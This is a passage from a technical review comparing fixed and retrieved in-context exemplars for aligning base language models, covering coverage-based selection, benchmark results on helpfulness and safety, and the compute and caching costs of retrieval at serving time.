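Coverage should matter most when no stored query resembles the whole of the new one. Researchers test this with compositional splits, where the pool contains the parts of each test query but few or no examples that combine them. *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (Levy, Bogin and Berant, 2022) uses a calendar dataset of this kind, in which some pool items create events, others look up people in an organisation, and every test query does both.

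The paper's main method, Cover-LS, chooses exemplars that cover parts of the answer instead of parts of the query. Because the correct answer is unknown, a small fine-tuned T5 model first predicts it. Cover-LS breaks the prediction into fragments, such as a function with its argument, and works through them from largest to smallest. For each fragment still uncovered, it takes the most similar exemplar whose answer contains that fragment, then removes all others whose answers have the same structure. A simpler version, Cover-Utt, skips the prediction and covers the words of the query.

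The table shows Codex's accuracy with up to 24 exemplars. The two calendar columns differ in how many pool items combine events with people. GeoQuery consists of questions about US geography, and its test answers here are longer than any in the pool. COVR-10 has artificial questions with a small vocabulary.

| Selection method | Calendar, 32 combined items | Calendar, none | GeoQuery, longer answers | COVR-10 |
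|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0 | 1.3 | 30.7 | 69.4 |
| Top-k (BM25) | 50.3 | 17.0 | 64.3 | 61.8 |
| Determinantal | 59.7 | 34.7 | 74.3 | 62.7 |
| Cover-Utt | 69.7 | 35.3 | 73.7 | 78.1 |
| Cover-LS | 73.5 | 0.3 | 72.7 | 64.4 |

With 32 combined items in the pool, Cover-LS beat top-k by 23 points, and with only four exemplars it did about as well as top-k with 24. But with no combined items, Cover-LS failed almost completely. T5, which predicted the answers, had never seen a combined one and got every test query wrong, so Cover-LS chose exemplars that covered the wrong fragments. Covering the words of the query is safer when no available model can predict the answer reliably.

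Gupta and colleagues report an even larger gain on a version of the calendar test with 32 combined items, from 11.9% with cosine similarity to 61.2% with Set-BSR. Part of this gain is due to the weak cosine baseline, since BM25 scored 29.4%.

Ye, Wu and colleagues tested CEIL on the same kind of split. With Codex, CEIL scored 55.3%, compared with 48.1% for EPR and 49.7% for nearest neighbours. With GPT-Neo, every method scored close to zero when the pool had eight combined items or fewer, so choosing good exemplars did not make up for the model's inability to combine them.

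Gao and colleagues point out that neither Cover-LS nor CEIL accounts for how the order or number of exemplars affects the answer.

### Where diversity doesn't help

Choosing a set for coverage can greatly reduce accuracy on simple tasks. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, GPT-Neo scored 90.9% when BSR ranked exemplars individually, 86.9% with random exemplars, and 61.5% with Set-BSR. Set-BSR also did slightly worse than BSR on GSM8K and on DROP, a reading task that involves arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues explain that the greedy search selects only for what is still uncovered, so it may add an exemplar that matches one leftover phrase and is otherwise irrelevant.

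The size of the parts matters too. On semantic parsing with Codex, covering single words with BM25 lowered the average from 60.9% to 56.4%, while covering phrases of up to four words raised it from 59.1% to 64.5%. Cover-Utt also covers single words but did well, possibly because it takes the most similar exemplar for each uncovered word, which keeps the set relevant.

*The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Zhao and Huang, 2025) compares the same selection rules across several kinds of task. Its "top-k with diversity" rule resembles marginal relevance but subtracts a candidate's average similarity to the exemplars already chosen, instead of its highest. Another rule first reduces the pool to 100 varied exemplars, then retrieves from those. The table shows accuracy for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with four exemplars.

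| Task | Random | Top-k | Top-k with diversity | Top-k from 100 varied exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries (GeoQuery) | 12.5 | 62.8 | 71.1 | 33.8 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.3 | 94.1 | 92.8 | 91.5 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 71.2 | 72.5 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| Reading (SQuAD) | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 74.0 | 72.7 | 73.9 | 74.5 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that diversity helps more on harder tasks. The GeoQuery results clearly support this, but the evidence from reading comprehension is weaker. On SQuAD, random exemplars did best and adding diversity to top-k changed almost nothing, so the problem may be retrieving similar exemplars at all.

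The benefit of adding exemplars seems to depend on how much the model has to learn from its prompt. On SQuAD, a single random exemplar raised the score from 42.3% to 68.6%, mostly by showing the expected answer format, and three more added only about 7 points. On GeoQuery, going from one retrieved exemplar to four raised the score from 37.1% to 63.0%, because the model was still learning an unfamiliar language.

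Diversity can also help when the stored exemplars come from a different domain than the queries. On a sentiment task with film reviews as queries, plain top-k did best when the exemplars were also film reviews, but top-k with diversity did better when they were Amazon product reviews.

### Building a fixed set that covers many queries

A retrieval system has to cover only the parts of the query it has received, while a developer who builds a fixed set has to cover all the queries that users might send. The fixed set can't contain every fact or skill those queries need, but it can show the main kinds of answer.

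The coverage formula still works if expected queries take the place of the parts. For a fixed set E and a sample of expected queries Q, it becomes:

cover(E) = Σ_{q ∈ Q} p(q) · max_{e ∈ E} s(q, e)

The weight p(q) is the share of traffic that resembles q. A developer can raise it for rare but important requests, such as dangerous ones. Only the closest exemplar counts for each query, so a second exemplar of a kind already in the set adds little.

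Without a sample of expected queries, the developer can use the pool itself and divide it into clusters, taking one exemplar from each. The standard method, k-means, works as follows:

1. Encode every stored query as a vector, and choose k vectors as starting centres, where k is the number of exemplars wanted.
2. Assign each stored query to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it.
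4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.
5. From each cluster, take the stored query nearest the centre, together with its answer.

The clustering procedure reduces the total squared distance between the stored queries and their nearest centres, so it tends to choose typical queries. Xiao and colleagues built their set of 100 by repeatedly adding the query least like those already chosen. This gives more variety but is more likely to include garbled or eccentric requests. Auto-CoT, a 2022 method for building reasoning prompts, uses clustering partly because similar examples with wrong answers can mislead a model in the same way.

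Clustering has a weakness when used to choose exemplars for an assistant, because an encoder tends to group queries by topic, while a fixed set needs to cover different kinds of response. A request for help breaking into a house may land in the same cluster as ordinary questions about locks. Requests the assistant should refuse would then be scattered across many clusters, and the query nearest each centre would probably be one it should answer. With only three clusters, each would also contain very different requests.

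The alternative is to list the types of request first and choose an exemplar for each, as Lin and colleagues did by hand for URIAL. A developer could also cluster the pool within each type, which would guarantee that the set includes a refusal while still choosing typical requests.

### Evidence from open-ended instructions

None of the selection experiments in this section used open-ended instructions, and the largest gains all came from semantic parsing. Coverage suits that task unusually well because a program needs particular commands, and under the usual scoring a single missing one makes the whole answer wrong. By contrast, a poem about the elements can score decently without a chemistry example in the prompt, because the base model learned about the elements in pretraining. Most requests to an assistant seem closer to SQuAD than to GeoQuery in that respect.

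Indirect evidence from experiments with fixed sets suggests that covering more subjects matters little, since random exemplars from a good dataset could match URIAL on first turns and URIAL's eight-exemplar version hardly changed the average score. Covering refusals matters more, since Hua and colleagues' set without a refusal was clearly less safe than URIAL. The sets differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that a small fixed set should prioritise requests that call for different behaviour.

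## What the direct comparisons show about instruction following

Two studies, Lin et al. (2023) and Hua et al. (2025), have compared fixed and retrieved exemplars on the same base model using open-ended requests. Both tested Llama-2-7B on just-eval-instruct, and in both, the fixed set URIAL scored well above every retrieved set.

However, URIAL differs from the retrieved sets in several ways besides being fixed. For example, its answers are in a different style, and it always includes a refusal. The two studies therefore don't show that using the same exemplars for every query helped. In a third study, from 2024, retrieved exemplars with carefully improved answers scored higher than URIAL.

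### Retrieval from 800,000 pairs

Lin and colleagues built their pool from UltraChat and open-instruct, a collection of instruction datasets. They cleaned the data and favoured pairs with longer answers, leaving about 800,000. They retrieved exemplars by embedding similarity, using the general-purpose encoder MPNet to embed the text and the FAISS library to search the vectors.

The paper compared this retrieved set with three other prompts. The first had no exemplars, only headings to mark the query and the answer. The second was a plain fixed set, with answers in a basic style. For the question about renewable energy, the paper's example of such an answer starts "Solar energy, wind energy" and has no greeting or explanation. The third was URIAL with its usual three exemplars. The results table doesn't give the number of exemplars in the plain and retrieved sets.

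The table shows the scores on just-eval-instruct. The last row shows the fine-tuned chat version of the same model.

| Prompt | Helpful | Clear | Factual | Deep | Engaging | Safe | Average | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 3.05 | 3.83 | 3.14 | 2.69 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 2.90 | 162 |
| Plain fixed set | 3.32 | 4.33 | 3.56 | 2.67 | 3.23 | 1.97 | 3.18 | 87 |
| Retrieved set | 3.98 | 4.52 | 4.00 | 3.62 | 4.02 | 2.17 | 3.72 | 157 |
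| URIAL | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 | 200 |
| Fine-tuned model | 4.10 | 4.83 | 4.26 | 3.91 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4.47 | 247 |

The retrieved set did better than the plain fixed set on every aspect, and its average was almost halfway between the plain set's and URIAL's. The largest gains were in depth (0.95) and engagement (0.79).

Lin and colleagues conclude that well-written exemplars in a suitable style work better than relevant ones retrieved for each query. They tested retrieval only on Llama-2-7B, so the results don't show whether a stronger base model would make better use of relevant exemplars.

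### Retrieval from 40 questions

Hua and colleagues used retrieval as a baseline for RIDE, their method for building fixed sets. The retrieval pool contained only the 40 questions that had ranked highest for value impact, half of which were unsafe requests.

They compared six kinds of prompt:

- URIAL's system text with no exemplars
- a plain fixed set made up of the two best factual exemplars and the best safety exemplar
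- the exemplars in the pool most similar to the query
- three exemplars chosen by TopK + ConE, which ranks similar exemplars by how predictable they make the query
- URIAL
- the three sets that RIDE produced

Hua and colleagues tested on the 950 just-eval-instruct prompts they had not used to rank exemplars, and GPT-4o rated all the answers, including those to harmful requests. To save on judging costs, they ran the baselines other than URIAL only on Llama-2-7B. The table includes two of the three RIDE sets.

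| Prompt | Helpful | Clear | Factual | Deep | Engaging | Safe | Average | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System text only | 2.94 | 3.65 | 2.79 | 2.57 | 3.66 | 2.24 | 2.98 | 212 |
| Plain fixed set | 3.21 | 3.96 | 3.26 | 2.85 | 4.00 | 2.55 | 3.31 | 225 |
| Retrieved set | 3.27 | 3.87 | 3.19 | 3.17 | 4.04 | 2.75 | 3.38 | 229 |
| TopK + ConE | 3.44 | 4.16 | 3.45 | 3.20 | 4.02 | 2.80 | 3.51 | 226 |
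| URIAL | 3.98 | 4.52 | 3.98 | 3.64 | 4.36 | 4.42 | 4.15 | 240 |
| RIDE, three factual exemplars | 4.09 | 4.56 | 3.87 | 3.82 | 4.52 | 2.81 | 3.95 | 303 |
| RIDE, two factual and one refusal | 3.95 | 4.52 | 3.95 | 3.69 | 4.40 | 4.45 | 4.16 | 238 |

Re-ranking the neighbours with ConE added 0.13 to the average, mostly through clarity and factuality, but still left it 0.64 below URIAL.

It is unclear whether the retrieved answers were original or rewritten. In describing the baseline, the paper refers to a pool that, according to an appendix, holds rewritten exemplars. That pool would have 60 answers to its 40 questions, because the safety questions are answered in two styles. If the retrieved exemplars came from this pool, their answers were rewritten, and they still did much worse than URIAL.

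The scores suggest that the retrieved examples had not been rewritten. Rewriting greatly improved engagement in separate tests, but here the retrieved set scored 4.04 for engagement, only slightly above the plain fixed set's 4.00.

### Where URIAL's lead comes from

Safety is one-sixth of the average score on just-eval-instruct, so a very low safety score can hide a fairly small difference in the other aspects. The table shows URIAL's lead over ordinary retrieval, calculated from the scores for each aspect.

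| Aspect | Lin and colleagues | Hua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Clarity | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Factuality | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Depth | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Engagement | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Safety | 2.12 | 1.67 |
| All six | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| All except safety | 0.32 | 0.59 |

In Lin and colleagues' test, safety accounts for 57% of URIAL's lead. On the other five aspects, URIAL averages 4.34 and the retrieved set 4.03. In Hua and colleagues' test, safety accounts for 36% of the lead, and on the other aspects URIAL averages 4.10 and the retrieved set 3.51. The averages that exclude safety are more relevant for an assistant that receives few harmful requests.

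A fixed set isn't automatically safer. None of the exemplars in the RIDE set with three factual exemplars is a refusal, and its safety score of 2.81 is almost the same as the 2.80 for TopK + ConE. Yet it averages 4.17 on the other five aspects, compared with 3.65 for TopK + ConE. Its answers were about a third longer, which may have contributed to the higher average.

Including a refusal isn't always enough to make answers safe. The plain fixed set had a safety exemplar and still scored only 2.55. This is surprising because when Hua and colleagues tried their 20 safety exemplars one at a time, in the original wording, the exemplars raised the safety score by an average of 1.93. Perhaps the two factual exemplars in the fixed set encouraged the model to answer everything, but Hua and colleagues didn't test this.

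Apart from safety, the two studies disagree about where URIAL helps most. Lin and colleagues found the largest difference in engagement, which fits their view that URIAL mainly teaches a style. Hua and colleagues found the largest difference in factuality and the smallest in engagement. But their judge had no reference answers, and its factuality scores also rose when they changed only the style of an exemplar, so a higher score may partly reflect a more confident or detailed answer.

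### Why retrieval helped more in one study

Retrieval beat the plain fixed set by 0.54 in Lin and colleagues' study and by only 0.07 in Hua and colleagues'. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this gap, but neither tested any of the explanations below.

The most obvious difference is the size of the pool. A pool of 800,000 pairs has a good chance of containing a request of the same kind as the user's, and often one on the same subject. In a pool of 40, half of them unsafe requests, the nearest match for a poem about the elements might be a guide to making coffee. Liu, Shen and colleagues' tests on GPT-3 also found similarity search more useful with a larger pool. A small pool may also supply refusals as exemplars for harmless requests, which would make the answers less helpful.

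Answer length may also explain part of the difference. In Lin and colleagues' test, answers were 87 words long with the plain fixed set and 157 with the retrieved set. Longer answers have more room for depth, and depth alone accounts for 29% of retrieval's gain. In Hua and colleagues' test, answers were nearly the same length with both sets, but depth still rose by 0.32 and safety by 0.20, while clarity and factuality fell slightly.

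Hua and colleagues' plain fixed set was also a stronger baseline than Lin and colleagues', because it consisted of the exemplars with the highest value impact. Retrieval could replace these with exemplars that were closer to the query but less useful overall.

Finally, a difference of 0.07 may be chance. Neither paper gives confidence intervals for these scores. As a rough guide, suppose safety scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and each method answers 200 harmful prompts. The standard error of the difference between two methods, treating their scores as independent, is then:

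√2 × 1.5 / √200 = 0.15

Retrieval's 0.20 gain in safety is only slightly larger than this, while URIAL's leads of 2.12 and 1.67 are each more than ten times this size.

A simple way to test the effect of pool size would be to repeat Lin and colleagues' experiment with random samples of 40, 1,000 and 100,000 pairs from the same pool. If the gain almost disappeared with 40 pairs, pool size would be the likely explanation.

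### What else differs between the prompts

#### The style of the answers

Rewriting is probably the most important difference. Hua and colleagues measured its effect by having GPT-4o rewrite the answers of the 20 factual exemplars in their pool in several styles. The table shows the average value impact of each version. The questions stayed the same, so the differences come from the answers.

| Style of the answer | Helpfulness | Depth | Engagement | Average over six aspects |
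|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.56 | 0.18 |
| Introduction, list and summary | 1.19 | −0.42 | −1.63 | 0.18 |
| Longer | 1.60 | 0.42 | −1.47 | 0.37 |
| Conversational | 1.24 | −0.57 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| All three changes together | 1.69 | 0.74 | 1.32 | 1.02 |

Making all three changes raised the average effect from 0.18 to 1.02. That gain of 0.84 is larger than URIAL's lead over retrieval in the same study. Lengthening the answers alone had a much smaller effect, so length doesn't explain all of the benefit.

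These scores come from only 50 prompts, and GPT-4o both rewrote the exemplars and judged the results, so it may have given higher scores to answers in its own style. The scores also don't measure how much rewriting would improve a retrieved set, where the exemplars change with every query.

When Hua and colleagues rewrote safety exemplars in the same combined style, however, the exemplars' effect on safety fell from 1.93 to 0.31. It rose to 2.19 when they instead used a clear refusal followed by a reason and some advice. A developer who rewrites a whole pool in one friendly style could therefore weaken its refusals.

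#### The system text

Lin and colleagues gave URIAL a system text but left it out of the retrieved prompts. The system text probably explains little of URIAL's lead, because in Huang and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, adding it to URIAL's headings and exemplars raised the safety score only from 4.75 to 4.97.

But a system text could improve safety more with a retrieved set, which may contain no refusals. When Huang and colleagues added the system text to a prompt with headings and no exemplars, safety rose from 1.47 to 3.19. A retrieved set with the same text might therefore have scored well above the 2.17 that Lin and colleagues measured. The size of the gain is uncertain, since retrieved exemplars that answer harmful requests could work against the text's instructions.

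#### Answer length

In Lin and colleagues' test, URIAL's answers were 28% longer than those from the retrieved set, so some of its lead may come from the judge's preference for long answers. The version of URIAL with eight exemplars was closer in length, averaging 179 words per answer, 14% more than with retrieval. Its average score excluding safety was 4.25, compared with 4.03 for retrieval.

In Hua and colleagues' test, URIAL's answers were only 5% longer, but its lead on the five ordinary aspects was nearly twice as large as in the first study. Length can't explain much of that lead. The judge may still have scored URIAL's answers higher because of their numbered lists and friendly closings.

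#### Overlap with the benchmark

A large pool may contain near copies of the test prompts. AlpacaEval supplies 42% of the prompts in just-eval-instruct and draws on several older collections, including Self-Instruct and OpenAssistant. Open-instruct gathers training data from some of the same projects. Lin and colleagues cleaned their pool but don't mention removing queries that resemble the benchmark.

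Any such copies would probably help the retrieved set, because retrieval could put a ready-made answer in the prompt. Retrieval would then do worse on new requests, and URIAL's true lead on ordinary requests would be larger than the measured one.

The just-eval-instruct benchmark could also favour URIAL. The team that designed URIAL also wrote the benchmark and its judging instructions, which reward an engaging, conversational tone. Hua and colleagues used the same benchmark, so their results don't rule out this advantage. A test with different requests and human raters would be more convincing.

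### Retrieved exemplars with improved answers

*Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined retrieval with answers that a model had improved in advance. Its pool had only 16 exemplars, three from URIAL and 13 written by GPT-4 Turbo.

They improved the answers one exemplar at a time:

1. GPT-4 Turbo chooses the criteria that matter for the query. A question about recent news, for example, calls for an answer that admits the limits of the model's knowledge. It can also propose new criteria.
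2. It scores the current answer on those criteria and explains what is wrong with it.
3. It uses this feedback to write several new versions of the answer.
4. The software keeps the most promising versions and repeats the process.

A similar search then produced a system text for each base model. When a user sends a query, the software retrieves the two exemplars most similar to it and places them after the system text.

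GPT-4 Turbo also judged the final answers. The table shows average scores for the five aspects other than safety. The last column uses a basic system text instead of the optimised one.

| Base model | URIAL | Two retrieved exemplars, optimised system text | Two retrieved exemplars, basic system text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.56 | 4.06 | 4.04 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.97 | 4.23 | 4.17 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.78 | 3.88 | Not reported |

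The optimised system text made little difference, so most of the improvement must come from the exemplars. The largest gains over URIAL were in depth, which rose by 0.98 on Mistral-7B and 0.73 on Llama-2-70B. Longer exemplars may partly explain this, but the main results don't include answer lengths.

The Llama-3-8B comparison isn't reliable, because the paper gives the same scores on all five aspects for URIAL on this model and URIAL on the fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. One of the two rows is probably a copying error.

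These results weaken the claim that fixed exemplars are better than retrieved ones, but they don't show that retrieval caused the improvement, because Singla and colleagues didn't test a fixed pair of exemplars with equally improved answers. Such a pair might have scored just as well, especially since a pool of 16 offers few close matches.

Another of their tests suggests that the wording of the answers matters even with retrieval. On the fine-tuned Mistral-7B, they kept the retrieval method the same but replaced the changing criteria with a single list that applied to every exemplar. The average fell by at least 0.16, to 3.86.

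Singla and colleagues left out the safety scores because every method scored consistently high. Retrieved sets scored only 2.17 and 2.75 on safety in the other two studies. Singla and colleagues' pool includes URIAL's refusal example, so a harmful query has a good chance of retrieving it, but without the scores we can't tell how reliably this works.

The scores also depend heavily on how each study ran its evaluation. On the five aspects other than safety, Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.58 in Lin and colleagues' test, 4.42 in Hua and colleagues' and 3.56 in Singla and colleagues'. Singla and colleagues describe their judge as stricter than the original, and the decoding settings may also have differed. The gap of about one point between the highest and lowest averages is larger than the difference between most of the methods, so comparisons are only meaningful within a study.

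### The missing experiment

To find out whether retrieval or answer style matters more, researchers would need to test all four combinations with the same exemplar pool. The table shows the closest available average scores for each combination.

| Selection | Plain answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 3.18 (Lin and colleagues); 3.31 (Hua and colleagues) | 4.33; 4.15 (URIAL) |
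| Retrieved set | 3.72; 3.38 | No clear test |

Singla and colleagues tested the setup closest to the fourth combination, but they used a different judge and different models, and they report no matching scores for the other three combinations.

If retrieval helped rewritten exemplars as much as plain ones, we could estimate the missing scores by adding its gain to URIAL's score:

- Lin and colleagues: 4.33 + (3.72 − 3.18) = 4.87
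- Hua and colleagues: 4.15 + (3.38 − 3.31) = 4.22

The first estimate isn't believable, because GPT-4 scored only 4.80 on the same test. The two gains probably overlap, because retrieval in Lin and colleagues' study mostly improved depth and engagement, as does rewriting.

The overlap is easy to measure once all four scores are available. Let F and R stand for fixed and retrieved sets, with a subscript for plain or rewritten answers:

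overlap = (R_plain − F_plain) − (R_rewritten − F_rewritten)

A value of zero means retrieval helps equally with plain and rewritten answers. If the value equals the whole gain from retrieval with plain answers, retrieval adds nothing after rewriting. A negative value would mean relevant exemplars are more useful when their answers are well written.

A fair version of the experiment would work as follows:

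1. Take one large pool and remove every query that closely resembles a test prompt.
2. Draw several fixed sets from the pool and average their scores, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky choice.
3. Retrieve the same number of exemplars for each test prompt.
4. Have a model rewrite the chosen answers in one style while keeping their content.
5. Put the same system text and the same refusal exemplar in every prompt.
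6. Report safety separately from the other scores, and either control for answer length or ask human raters to compare answers of similar length.

With 1,000 test prompts and three exemplars for each, the fourth step requires the model to rewrite at most 3,000 retrieved answers, not the whole pool. But rewriting can change an answer's content as well as its style. Hua and colleagues warn that a model may introduce false information when it alters content, and a strong model may also correct existing errors. Researchers would have to check a sample of the rewritten answers against the originals.

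A smaller experiment would keep URIAL in the prompt and add a fourth exemplar, either fixed or retrieved for each query. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* describes a greedy search in which most of the candidates improved Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score when added to URIAL as a fourth exemplar. Those candidates were random, so the experiment would test whether a relevant exemplar helps more than a random one.

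The experiment should also use newer models. The reliable comparisons all use base models from 2023, and even Llama-3-8B is from 2024. A limited search found no direct comparison on a base model from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, from 2025, builds on URIAL, but its method is meant to reduce the model's reliance on exemplars during generation, not to choose better ones.

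Newer base models trained on instruction data may gain less from exemplars of any kind, so researchers should also test a prompt without exemplars to check whether fixed or retrieved sets still help.

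## What retrieval costs at run time

Retrieval takes more computation at run time than a fixed set, which the server can cache. It needs an index and a search for each query, but by far the largest share of the extra computation comes from the model processing new exemplars every time.

### The operations behind one answer

For each token it processes, a transformer does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. With N parameters and n tokens, that gives:

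operations ≈ 2 · N · n

Han set aside 3,000 tokens for retrieved exemplars. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 3,000 = 4.2 × 10¹³ operations to process them.

The table compares this with the other steps. It assumes an encoder with 110 million parameters, stored and new queries of 50 tokens each, and a search that checks every vector in a pool of 800,000. The answer has 300 tokens, or about 200 words, the average length with URIAL on Llama-2-7B.

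| Step | How often | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Encode 800,000 stored queries | Once | 8.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Encode the user's query | Every query | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Compare it with every stored vector | Every query | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
| Read 3,000 tokens of retrieved exemplars | Every query | 4.2 × 10¹³ |
| Read URIAL's 1,011 tokens | Once, if the cache keeps them | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Write the answer | Every query | 4.2 × 10¹² |

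Encoding and searching together take less than a three-thousandth of the operations needed to read the exemplars, so a faster search would save almost no computation. Building the index takes as much computation as reading exemplars for about 210 queries. Re-ranking, however, can require a lot of computation. If the answering model has to score 20 neighbours of 300 tokens each, it reads 6,000 tokens before the software chooses the exemplars.

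Storage is modest for both methods. With 768 numbers per vector and 4 bytes per number, the index takes 800,000 × 768 × 4 bytes, or about 2.5 GB. For the fixed set, the server stores a key and a value for each token in every layer. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with vectors of 4,096 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes at 16-bit precision:

2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.5 MB per token

Gim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Cache*, give the same figure. URIAL's prompt therefore takes about 0.5 GB.

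These estimates leave out attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. Under the approximate formula in *Prompt Cache*, attention adds about 11% to the computation needed to read 3,000 tokens. Even with caching, the model must still attend to the exemplars while it writes its answer. With URIAL in the cache, this adds about 4% to the operations for each new token, and the share grows with prompt length.

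Reducing the number of operations doesn't shorten the wait by the same proportion. Gim and colleagues timed a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a 3,000-token context on one consumer graphics card. Caching cut the wait for the first token from 900 to 90 milliseconds, but each later token took 32 milliseconds either way. A 300-token answer would thus take about 9.7 seconds instead of 10.5. The model can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time, so a single user mostly notices a shorter pause at the start. The saving matters more on a busy server, where the time saved on one user's exemplars could go to other requests.

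### How a server reuses a prefix

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source serving program, explains how the software recognises text it has already processed. It splits each prompt into blocks of tokens and gives each block a hash, a short code computed from the block's contents and the hash of the block before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, tokens in block i, other identifiers)

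For a new prompt, the server looks up these hashes in order, reuses the stored keys and values for every block that matches, and computes the rest. The reuse doesn't change the model's output, because an identical prefix produces identical keys and values.

Because each hash depends on the previous one, a single changed token invalidates its own block and every block after it. If two prompts differ only in the first of three exemplars, the server has to process all three again. The stored keys and values for the last two would be wrong even if the lookup found them, because they depend on the text that comes before.

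The server also caches only full blocks. With 16 tokens per block, URIAL fills 63 blocks, which cover 1,008 of its 1,011 tokens. The model processes the last three tokens again with each user's query.

When memory runs short, the server discards the blocks that have gone unused for longest. Every request uses the fixed set, so a busy service keeps it in memory. A service that receives one request an hour alongside other traffic may lose the set between requests, and the fixed set would then save little compared with a retrieved set of the same length.

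A server can also keep customers' caches apart. Otherwise, one customer could send a guessed prompt and learn from a fast response that someone else had recently used it. vLLM prevents this by adding a secret value, or "salt", to the first block's hash. Customers with different salts can't share blocks, so the server computes and stores the same fixed exemplars separately for each salt.

Prefix caching can still help with retrieval inside a conversation. If the software keeps the exemplars it retrieved for the first message, the server can process them once and reuse the cached result for each follow-up. If it retrieves new exemplars at every turn and puts them at the start of the prompt, the server has to process them and the whole conversation again.

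### Caching each exemplar separately

Prefix caching treats the prompt as one continuous text. *Prompt Cache* instead stores the keys and values for separate pieces of text, called modules, and joins them when a request needs them. Each exemplar could be a module. The process has four steps:

1. The developer writes a schema that lists the modules and their positions.
2. The model processes each module on its own, and the server stores the keys and values.
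3. For each request, the server copies the stored values for the chosen modules and joins them together.
4. The model processes only the new text, such as the user's query.

Storing the modules in the graphics card's own memory made the first token arrive 5 to 10 times sooner on documents of about 5,000 tokens. Storing them in the computer's main memory, which is larger but slower to reach, made it arrive 1.5 to 3 times sooner.

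The drawback is that the modules can't attend to one another. The table shows how this affected Llama-2-7B's scores on four of the eight tests that Gim and colleagues report. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Ordinary processing | Separate modules |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several Wikipedia pages (2WikiMultiHopQA) | 16.63 | 13.95 |
| Questions that need several steps (MuSiQue) | 7.31 | 8.57 |
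| Finding the right passage | 7.50 | 4.25 |
| Summarising government reports | 24.67 | 25.37 |

The paper concludes that accuracy is comparable overall. But several baseline scores are so low that they give little indication of how much accuracy a more capable model would lose, and all the modules were documents rather than exemplars.

When modules often appear together, developers can also store them as a group, which restores the missing attention but uses more memory. *CacheBlend* (2024) instead recomputes the keys and values for a small fraction of the tokens after joining the texts. *QCFuse* (Yan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) takes the query into account when combining stored texts.

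Memory limits how large a pool the server can store this way. At 300 tokens per exemplar, Llama-2-7B would need about 6 GB for a pool of 40, 1.5 TB for Han's 9,716 pairs and 126 TB for Lin and colleagues' 800,000. For a large pool, a developer could cache only the exemplars that the software retrieves most often.

### Retrieving from a cached pool

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, tested a version designed for exemplars. They divided the pool at random into blocks of 50 exemplars. The model processed each block while attending to that block, the two before it and the first block in the pool. For each query, BM25 selected 30% of the blocks, and the model attended only to their stored keys and values.

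They compared this with ordinary retrieval, a fixed prompt containing the whole pool, and fine-tuning. The table shows speed in queries per second and average accuracy on five classification datasets. The Llama-2 model had extra training for longer contexts, and the two models ran on different hardware.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, 30,000-token pool: speed | Accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, 90,000-token pool: speed | Accuracy |
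|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval without a cache | 0.8 | 85% | 0.4 | 91% |
| Whole pool as a cached fixed prompt | 1.5 | 84% | 6.8 | 91% |
| Retrieval of cached blocks | 3.4 | 84% | 7.7 | 90% |
| Fine-tuning | 6.6 | 77% | 8.9 | 83% |

Caching the blocks made retrieval about 4 times as fast on Llama-2-7B and 19 times as fast on Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered accuracy by about one point on average. The drop was larger on some datasets. On Clinic-150, which has 151 labels, Llama-2-7B scored 80% with cached blocks and 86% with the whole pool.

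With the newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, cached blocks were only slightly faster than the whole pool. This model uses grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share keys and values, so it stores a quarter as much per token as Llama-2-7B. A long cached prompt therefore takes much less memory than it did with Llama-2-7B, so retrieval saves less.

These speeds come from tasks where the answer is a short label, so processing the prompt takes most of the time. The difference would be smaller for an assistant that writes 300 tokens.

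Xiao, Li and colleagues also tested how much attention between blocks the method needs. They let Llama-2-7B use the whole 30,000-token pool and changed only what each block could attend to while the model processed the pool.

| What each block attends to | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All earlier exemplars | 84% |
| Itself, the two preceding blocks and the first block | 82% |
| Itself and the first block | 27% |
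| Only itself | 9% |

The last row shows a risk of caching exemplars separately, as *Prompt Cache* does with documents. The risk may be smaller for a short prompt, since attending to the first block alone seems to work when there are fewer than four blocks. But nobody appears to have tested a base model on open-ended requests with separately cached exemplars.

Reversing the order of the stored blocks lowered average accuracy from 83.4% to 79.4%. Without caching, reversing the order lowered it by only half a point. Putting the most relevant blocks last made no real difference.

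### Caching part of the prompt

Two simpler arrangements work with ordinary prefix caching, so the server doesn't have to join separately processed texts.

#### One set for each group of queries

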